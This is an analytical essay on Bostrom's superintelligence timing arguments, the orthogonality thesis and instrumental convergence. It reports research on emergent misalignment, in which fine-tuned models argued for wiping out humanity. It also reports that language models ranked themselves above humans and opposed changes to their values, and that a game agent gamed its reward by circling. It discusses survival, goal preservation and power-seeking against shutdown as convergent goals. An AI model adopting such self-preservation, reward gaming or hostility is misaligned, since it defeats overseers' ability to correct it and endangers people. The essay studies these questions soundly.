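Despite these dangers, Bostrom concluded in the 2003 paper that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought that if superintelligence was feasible, somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face the risk at some point. A successful superintelligence could then protect people from other threats, above all weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would not protect them from superintelligence.

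To put the argument in numbers, let *s* be the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and *n* the probability that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity survives with probability 1 − *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the probability falls to (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). With *s* at 20% and *n* at 5%, humanity's chance of survival is 80% if superintelligence comes first and 76% if nanotechnology does.

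But this assumes that *s* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If the extra years let researchers halve *s* to 10%, the later date gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and waiting is better. Bostrom's two pieces of advice are therefore in tension, because taking great care takes time. The argument also supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology more than it supports speed, since delaying nanotechnology would work as well as hurrying superintelligence.

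In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom no longer recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible. He still preferred it to arrive before other dangerous technologies, for the reason he had given in 2003, but said that the date might not matter if the order was right. He distinguished state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Hurrying reduces state risks, but delay can reduce step risks if people use the time to prepare, and he saw good reasons to think that a few more decades would make superintelligence considerably safer.

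In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder took up this distinction and modelled the choice between launching superintelligence and waiting for it to become safer. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### The 2026 calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the question with a working paper about people who are already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that with a superintelligence's medicine they would have 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps a healthy 20-year-old's annual risk of death for ever. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them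 more expected years as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. The launch is worthwhile on this measure at any risk below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the machine safer. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

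*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the present annual death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The delays in this table are calculated from his formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
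| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When progress is very slow, an early launch can be better because waiting adds so little safety. In the middle column, the optimal time to launch under the model is once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

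Bostrom then refined the model. The best delay in the basic model is longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the last. He also assumed that safety research would go fastest just after a system was finished, when researchers could test it. A pause at that point, often of months or a few years, would then do more good than an earlier one. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by becoming permanent, and said that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

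Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) described the paper as "a striking evolution" from the caution of the 2014 book. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's emphasis has changed, and his practical advice is closer to that of 2003 than to that of 2014. But in 2003 he wanted to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. *Astronomical Waste*, another of his papers from that year, argued that a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The 2026 model, by contrast, gives no weight to people not yet born. If they count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of those now alive, and a 19% risk becomes much harder to defend.

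In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom treats concern for existing people as one possible part of a more complex moral view. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he said he had originally planned to include the calculation for minimising existential risk. He had set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and said he might never get to it.

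## The orthogonality thesis

In the first part of *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each possible agent is a point. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other, and Bostrom wrote that possible agents can "freely vary" along them.

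Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom thought people find this hard to accept because the only intelligent minds they know are human, and human minds are much alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist.

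The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. Even if it could store the goal, it might not really have it, because an agent has a goal only if its decisions depend on it. A thermostat that stored the sentence "reduce human suffering" would go on switching the heating on and off as before. Minds that can modify themselves are also a problem, since an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

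Bostrom considered these constraints weak. The limits on memory and decision-making affect only unintelligent agents, and he was interested in superintelligent ones. John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a commentary posted on his blog, asked why similar incompatibilities could not exist for the most intelligent agents. Most philosophical objections to the thesis are attempts to identify such an incompatibility.

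### Four claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

| Claim | In the case of paperclips | What would count against it | Bostrom's position in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A superintelligence that wants only paperclips could exist | A reason why high intelligence excludes such a goal | He argued for this |
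| Ease | Anyone able to build a superintelligence could easily give it this goal, or any other | Goals that are much harder to install than others | He denied that it follows, and thought simple goals easier than human ones |
| Training | The methods that developers use would produce a machine with a goal like this | Methods that reliably produce good goals | He did not argue for this |
| Independence | A machine's intelligence is no guide to whether it wants paperclips | A correlation between intelligence and goals | He did not argue for this, though "freely vary" can suggest it |

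Bostrom wrote in a footnote that although most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible under the thesis, giving a superintelligence a chosen goal could be difficult, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent.

Possibility and independence are different claims. Suppose people eventually build 1,000 superintelligences and only one of them wants paperclips above all else. The possibility claim is then true, even if machines become much more likely to have good goals as they become more intelligent. Independence doesn't imply that most superintelligences would have bad goals either. If 95% of machines have good goals at every level of intelligence, then intelligence and goals are unrelated, and 95% of superintelligences have good goals. The conclusion that a superintelligence would almost certainly have bad goals requires a further assumption, that its goal is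 in effect a random draw from all possible goals. But the goal wouldn't be random, because developers try to give a machine a particular goal, even if they may fail.

In *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed the name for much of the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the writer reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but the large shift in answers suggests that many respondents had never separated the two claims.

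### The argument from planning

Bostrom's direct argument takes up one sentence of the paper, in which he wrote that an intelligent search for the best plans can serve any goal. It has three steps:

1. Intelligence, in his sense, is skill at finding effective means to an end.
2. A search for means needs some goal by which to judge the plans it considers, but it can proceed in the same way whatever the goal is.
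3. So an agent's skill at this search does not determine its goal.

This is clearest for an agent that chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*, *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U*(*s*) is how much the agent wants it. Better prediction makes *P* more accurate, and better planning means comparing more actions or finding good ones sooner. Neither changes *U*. A programmer could take a *U* that counts cured patients, replace it with one that counts paperclips, and leave the rest of the program alone.

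But the formula describes only one design, and a brain has no separate component to swap in this way. Danaher noticed that Bostrom gave no formal defence of the claim for agents in general and only answered objections to it.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia-style article on LessWrong, contains an argument that does not depend on the formula. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. They would also remember to eat and would do any scientific research that might improve production. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so anyone who expects it to be less capable must explain which useful thought it could not have.

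This example is a good answer to the idea that a pointless goal would make its owner stupid. But the people making paperclips for the aliens developed their abilities as children, with curiosity, affection and many other ordinary motives. The example leaves open whether a mind could develop the same abilities while caring only about paperclips.

### Whether beliefs can motivate

One objection to the thesis is that a more intelligent agent will have more accurate beliefs, including beliefs about right and wrong, and that these beliefs will move it to act well. Bostrom pointed out that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the last step. Hume thought that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. The belief that it is raining leads you to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. On this view, a machine could believe that killing is wrong and still have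 no inclination to avoid it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right, so Bostrom described three ways in which his thesis could survive if Hume was wrong.

A belief might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a stronger desire. Danaher doubted this, because he thought that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, would provide decisive reasons. But people who sincerely believe that they should give more to charity often spend the money on themselves, though the belief may still motivate them somewhat. Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent that always has a stronger motive to do something else.

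An agent might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Danaher replied that good planning requires accurate beliefs about the world. This is true of beliefs that help predict what will happen. To manage people, the paperclip machine would have to know what they consider wrong and how they react to it, but it could know this without having a view on whether they are right.

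Bostrom's remaining suggestion was that someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, provided the builder could still make it pursue any given goal. Danaher rightly called this little more than a restatement of the thesis, because the proviso assumes what Bostrom had to show. Dropping the suggestion does little to weaken the thesis, since either of the other two would be enough to support it.

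### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Some philosophers think a fully rational agent could not have certain goals, however well it planned. Bostrom took his example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday.

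Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, and said only that the man need not be unintelligent. He could be very good at prediction and planning, and could use these skills to schedule every unpleasant operation for a Tuesday. Since Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence in this narrow sense, an intelligent but irrational agent is not a counterexample.

Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". He suspected that people with great skill at planning could not sustain such an attitude, and that this is why the example seems irrational. His suspicion has some merit. On Monday the man would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back, so he could lose two fees and end up where he started. A clever planner would foresee this and might make the Tuesday booking impossible to cancel, but he would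 still be planning against his own later preference.

The paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same every day. So even if the man's attitude to Tuesdays is a failure of planning, it doesn't follow that every strange goal is one.

Bostrom gave a similar answer about moral facts. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, he said, a machine might plan perfectly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. He defined intelligence this narrowly for a practical reason, because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do. The LessWrong article *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point, that a machine able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star would be no less powerful if someone declined to call it intelligent.

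### Moral realism and motivation

The mathematician Olle Häggström developed the moral objection more fully in 2018. He combined moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with the assumption that an intelligent enough agent could discover them. He added moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be moral.

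In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, Leonard Dung (2024) took the objection seriously because its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

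Dung replied that internalism is a claim about what counts as a genuine moral judgement. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice, yet have no inclination to follow that advice. The internalist would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and is only using the word "wrong" to report what other people call wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence declared killing to be wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarked "is not comforting".

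Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

This answers internalism as most philosophers understand it, but not the stronger view that moral truth moves any mind that grasps it. *Orthogonality Thesis* concedes that this view contradicts Bostrom's claim, and *The Domain of Orthogonality*, another post on LessWrong, argues that it would rule out a large part of his graph. To argue from this view that machines will be safe, its defenders would have to show that missing these truths always makes a mind worse at something else, such as physics or strategy. Otherwise, a machine could miss them and remain just as capable, and therefore could be just as dangerous.

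Peter Railton suggested a connection of this kind in 2020. Citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths, he proposed that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung answered that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a machine could be the best moral reasoner in the world without being motivated by its conclusions.

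That is enough to defend the possibility of intelligent machines that don't care about morality, which Railton did not deny. But he suggested that learners normally come to care about moral considerations as they learn to recognise them. If so, training might tend to produce moral machines even though other kinds are possible. The psychopaths are a difficulty for this suggestion, since many plan well enough to do great harm.

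*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader objection from biology. It argues that evolved intelligence has values built into it, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and it calls scenarios that separate intelligence from values "highly unrealistic". This is a good reason to think that a learning mind needs some values to direct its attention, but a poor guide to which values those will be, since wolves and sheep both evolved to learn what they need and want very different things.

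### Whether an advanced agent would change its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and could recognise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Dung agreed that it would probably have this ability. But Dung, like Bostrom, thought it would usually have no motive to use it, because it would judge any new goal by its existing one.

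People do revise their goals, however, and Dung offered two explanations. The first was that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people never give up. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers will starve for a cause. The second was that training may fix a machine's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning, which might not be true of people. This is more plausible but depends on the method of training.

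*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. This does little to help Bostrom's critics here, because an agent that is free to abandon a goal has no particular reason to adopt a moral one in its place. It could switch from making paperclips to making staples. Goal revision would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if it led intelligent agents towards the same goals, which again raises the question of whether moral truths can motivate any mind that understands them.

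### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, published the most detailed defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He began by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, could have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use, such as one that an agent would need twenty years to check.

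Armstrong therefore excluded goals of these two kinds and defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He avoided the dispute over moral realism by asking what someone could program. He counted an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals.

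Armstrong started with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to maximise a reward. AIXI works with any reward signal, so the thesis holds for it, but no computer could run it. He then imagined giving an agent with similarly impossible resources the job of designing a realistic machine to pursue its goal, and argued that the result would be a highly intelligent machine with that goal. This step has a gap, because if the thesis is false, even the best realistic machine for the goal might not be very good.

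Armstrong began his argument about human-level machines with the variety of human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He reasoned that if someone can build an AI as capable as a person, they can probably build one with any goal that some person has had. To extend the range of possible goals further, he used the example of people with a gun to their head, who will do almost anything but are no less intelligent because of the threat. A programmer could similarly combine an intelligent system with a simple routine that measures progress towards some goal and punishes the system when there is none. The whole machine would then pursue that goal, even though the intelligent part's only goal was survival.

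His best argument that the thesis holds for superintelligent machines involves an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a human-level machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Before each decision, the machine asks which option would lead to the most paperclips and follows the answer. The combination behaves like a superintelligence with the same goal. The weaker machine's choice of questions would limit the combination, but the machine could also ask the Oracle what to ask. Anyone rejecting the thesis would have to claim that nobody could ever build an Oracle, or that an Oracle would fail whenever its questioner had the wrong goal.

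Armstrong distinguished two ways in which the thesis could be wrong. Superintelligences designed by humans might all end up with one of a few goals, which he called convergence, or large categories of goals might be impossible for them, which he called incompleteness. Against convergence, he argued that designers who expected it would try to prevent it, and that all of them would have to fail for convergence to happen. He admitted that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to show. He also said that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but do not prove it.

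### The charge that the thesis is uninformative

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues instead that the thesis is too weak to matter. Its writer accepts that unfriendly superintelligence is probably possible but thinks this gives "almost no information" about how likely it is. Nearly all software engineers want to avoid destroying the world, so if goals compatible with human life are about as easy to install as any others, most advanced machines might have them. Developers might also build machines that perform limited services instead of pursuing open-ended goals. Both outcomes are possible even if everything Armstrong wrote is true.

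The complaint is correct about probability. Armstrong himself told designers that the thesis was relevant to them mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis the same modest reading.

But the warning is useful to anyone who expects intelligence alone to solve the problem. Armstrong found it surprisingly common for people to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and he cited published examples. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett described the idea that better performance brings better morality as "an unspoken assumption". Someone who makes this assumption has no reason to work on a machine's goals. Without that assumption, how much work is needed depends on how likely bad goals are, which the thesis cannot settle.

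Bostrom never offered the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. He wrote that people could still predict a machine's behaviour if they knew what its designers wanted and trusted the designers' competence. If someone made the machine by copying a human brain, they could also expect it to inherit some of that person's motives. He also thought some behaviour was predictable whatever the machine's final goal, and this idea became his second thesis.

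### Values in trained models

Evidence about the likelihood of different goals has to come from machines that people have trained. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. Dung noted that developers can train systems to maximise almost any reward very well, as long as the reward does not come too rarely. In one video game, a system learned to collect rewards by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing as its designers intended. This supports the idea that a skill can serve any goal. Dung left open whether almost any reward could also lead a system to acquire a very wide range of real-world abilities.

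Language models are the best place to look for an answer, because their abilities are broader than those of other AI systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests how models would act in situations from science fiction and concludes that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis. The paper suggests that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. If this is right, it is a reason for optimism about training, but it does not affect Bostrom's claim, because a kind of mind can be possible even if today's methods never produce it.

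In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined whether models' preferences change with capability. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

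The researchers then gave every outcome *x* an average score *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², choosing these numbers so that

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. A close fit means that the model's choices reflect a single underlying ranking.

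Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. They tested how often a model preferred *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but also *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They also found cases in which models valued themselves above humans. According to a summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), larger models expressed more opposition to changes in their values.

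These results count against independence, at least in its strongest form, because capability was related to how orderly the models' preferences were and to what they preferred about their own values. They are also relevant to training, since developers had not set out to make models that rank themselves above people. They don't count against possibility, because consistent preferences can still reflect very strange values. A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would also have no circular preferences. The preferences were also measured through answers to questions, and a model might act differently when carrying out a task.

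A second line of research examines what happens when developers change a model's training slightly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first found this after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

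In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained the model Llama-3.3-70B further on risky financial advice. The share of its answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and compared each model before and after training, using 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. They removed any item on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it. They also measured capability and coherence separately, so that they would not mistake confused answers for malicious ones.

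For 12 of the datasets, the researchers trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the misalignment came from the bad answers rather than the subject or the extra training. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

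This research shows that training can give a capable model broadly bad behaviour without making it incoherent. That fits Bostrom's claim about what is possible, though the models are far below superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would produce, because the researchers deliberately used bad examples, and good examples did little harm. They also compared only versions of the same model, so the results cannot show whether more intelligent models have better or worse goals.

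The research is most informative about how easy it is to change a model's goals. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow training made 27.7% of a model's responses broadly misaligned. When the researchers repeated the training while suppressing a pattern of internal activity that the model already had, none were. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Changing one habit in such a model may therefore change many others, in ways shaped by its earlier training. The programmer who replaces cured patients with paperclips in the formula has a much easier job, because in that design the goal is a separate part of the program.

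## The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's second thesis concerns the means an agent would use, whatever its final goal. He defined convergent instrumental values as things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Money is a familiar human example, since it helps people whether they want to travel, have a large family or give it all away.

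The definition claims that certain things would help an agent achieve most goals, and that many agents will try to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these claims goal realization and goal pursuit, and argues that the step from the first to the second needs a defence. Gallow makes the same complaint, saying that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time and would probably fail. Thorstad adds that agents usually care about several things at once. He says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

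Bostrom was inconsistent about how many agents would pursue these means. Just before the definition, he wrote that "almost any intelligent agent" probably would, but in the definition he wrote only "many". The weaker claim is much easier to defend but less useful for predicting what a particular machine will do. Thorstad thinks fears of an AI takeover require a stronger claim than either, namely that agents would pursue these means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. That further claim is part of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book.

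Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the main philosophical accounts do not support his alarming conclusions. To see why the account matters, suppose a machine has a 95% chance of finishing its task. A day spent acquiring more computers would raise this to 96%, and a day of ordinary work would raise it to 98%. Acquiring the computers promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but a machine that planned well would spend the day on ordinary work.

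Philosophers had used this form of argument long before Bostrom, usually to reach more optimistic conclusions. Sharadin mentions John Rawls, who based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever their idea of a good life. On one common reading, Kant argued that everyone has a reason to want a world where people help each other, since anyone may need help, whereas the agents Bostrom considered might not need anyone's help.

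### The debt to Omohundro

Bostrom took the idea from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had written two papers on it in 2008. Bostrom called them "pioneering" and said in a footnote that the underlying idea was the same as his own. Omohundro had argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

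Bostrom thought "drive" was short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He added in the footnote that his treatment differed "in some other more substantial ways", but didn't list them there. One visible difference is that Bostrom used the idea to make predictions. He expected this to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

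### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

Bostrom discussed five convergent goals: survival, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He had already defended goal preservation in 2003.

An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't have to fear death or value its own life. Bostrom claimed only that, in a fairly wide range of conditions, the agent would care "to some degree" about surviving. A program that can copy itself may lose nothing if someone deletes one copy, so he thought such an agent would have more reason to preserve its goal than any particular body.

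Bostrom expected many agents to want better reasoning and more information, because both improve decisions. The value of a piece of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it. Suppose a paperclip machine can dig at one of two sites. One has enough iron for 100 clips and the other has none, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it picks a site at random, it can expect 50 clips. A survey that identifies the right site raises this to 100, so the machine should do the survey if that means giving up fewer than 50 clips. In standard models, free information never has a negative value. Bostrom pointed out that these models leave out agents that want to remain ignorant of something, and agents whose rivals can see what they know.

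Bostrom also thought that an agent would ignore improvements that weren't worth the effort. For example, someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, if a clever enough bookmaker offers it, but a person who never bets has little reason to correct the fault. Similarly, an agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's favourite example was the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. By contrast, he thought an agent with open-ended goals would value intelligence very highly if it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future as it liked.

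Better technology lets an agent make more of what it wants from the same materials, but it takes resources to develop and learn, and it may not suit everyone. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient but made the Luddite weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Bostrom concluded that whether a technology is "better" depends on the agent's goals and circumstances. He thought a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to develop self-copying spacecraft and molecular manufacturing. But it might not develop a technology if it saw no use for it, had made a binding promise not to, or feared that the technology would help rebels if its own control weakened.

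Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have reason to keep gathering resources even if it had nobody to impress. People gather more than they need partly to impress each other, but he called it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a machine without this motive would stop early. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backups or defences, which would serve almost any goal. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to protect the planet and calculate how best to run it. Expansion would also take few of the machine's resources, because a single self-copying probe could start it.

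He considered whether the machine would stop if it cared less about events further in the future. Let *V* be the value of the resources that a probe launched at time *t* would bring, *C* the cost of launching it, both measured at launch, and *δ* the rate at which the machine discounts the future. The launch is then worth

*Ve*^(−*δt*) − *Ce*^(−*δt*) = (*V* − *C*)*e*^(−*δt*)

today. Discounting shrinks the benefit and the cost equally, so if *V* is greater than *C*, the launch is worthwhile even 100 million years from now.

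The argument assumes that an agent can expand with little effort and no competition. Bostrom accepted that agents without the necessary technology may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort, and that others may already have taken everything within a late starter's reach. He also admitted that nobody fully understood how a superintelligence's instrumental reasons would change if it suspected that others like it might exist. These are large exceptions, because any machine built in the near future would start out among people and rival systems that already control most of what it could use.

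### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Some goals give an agent no reason to want any of these things. Gallow imagined a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself or hoard resources would delay the milk. Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips has an equally modest goal but no deadline, so such delays wouldn't conflict with its goal.

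Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine and failure is worth 0, so it simply maximises its probability of success. When it has made the clips, it thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted or made a faulty one. Each check catches 90% of any remaining errors, and the machine corrects whatever it finds. After *n* checks, its probability of success is

1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

and the last check has added 0.09 × 0.1ⁿ. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if each check also costs the machine 0.0005, or a two-thousandth of the value of success.

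| Checks | Probability of success | Gain from the last check | Gain minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

When checks carry no penalty, the gain from another check never reaches zero, so the machine never stops. With the penalty, it stops after two checks. It still stops after four checks if the penalty is only a millionth of the value of success, and after seven if it is a billionth.

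The cost of checking would stop the machine only if it mattered to the machine, and a machine that wants only 32 paperclips would not care about the electricity bill. The designers would have to write a penalty into its goal, and the penalty would have to cover everything the machine might do to become more certain. If it covered only recounts, the machine could still use the Earth's resources to build a better measuring instrument. A second goal, even a minor one, would also end the checking once the gain from another check was small enough, although that goal might cause problems of its own.

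### Counting possible goals

There are infinitely many possible goals, so it is unclear what it means to say that most of them would give an agent reason to seek survival or resources. Several researchers have tried to make this precise by treating an agent's goal as random and asking what the agent would probably do. Their results differ mainly because they randomise the goal in different ways.

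Most later theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues presented in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. It follows an optimal policy, so it always makes the choices that bring the largest total. Turner and colleagues understood power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. As Thorstad sets out the model, they measured the power of a state *s* as

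Power(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*γ* is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, *V*\* is the largest total reward it can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

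Their main argument involves shuffling the rewards. Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms, and is rewarded only for where it ends up. Give the three endings rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order. Shutting down is best in only two of the six orders. With ten rooms behind the door, it is best in one-eleventh of the orders. The theorem generalises this to any case where one choice gives access to a copy of everything that another offers, and nothing else leads to either set of states. At least as many shuffles then favour the choice with more options as favour the other, whatever the original rewards were.

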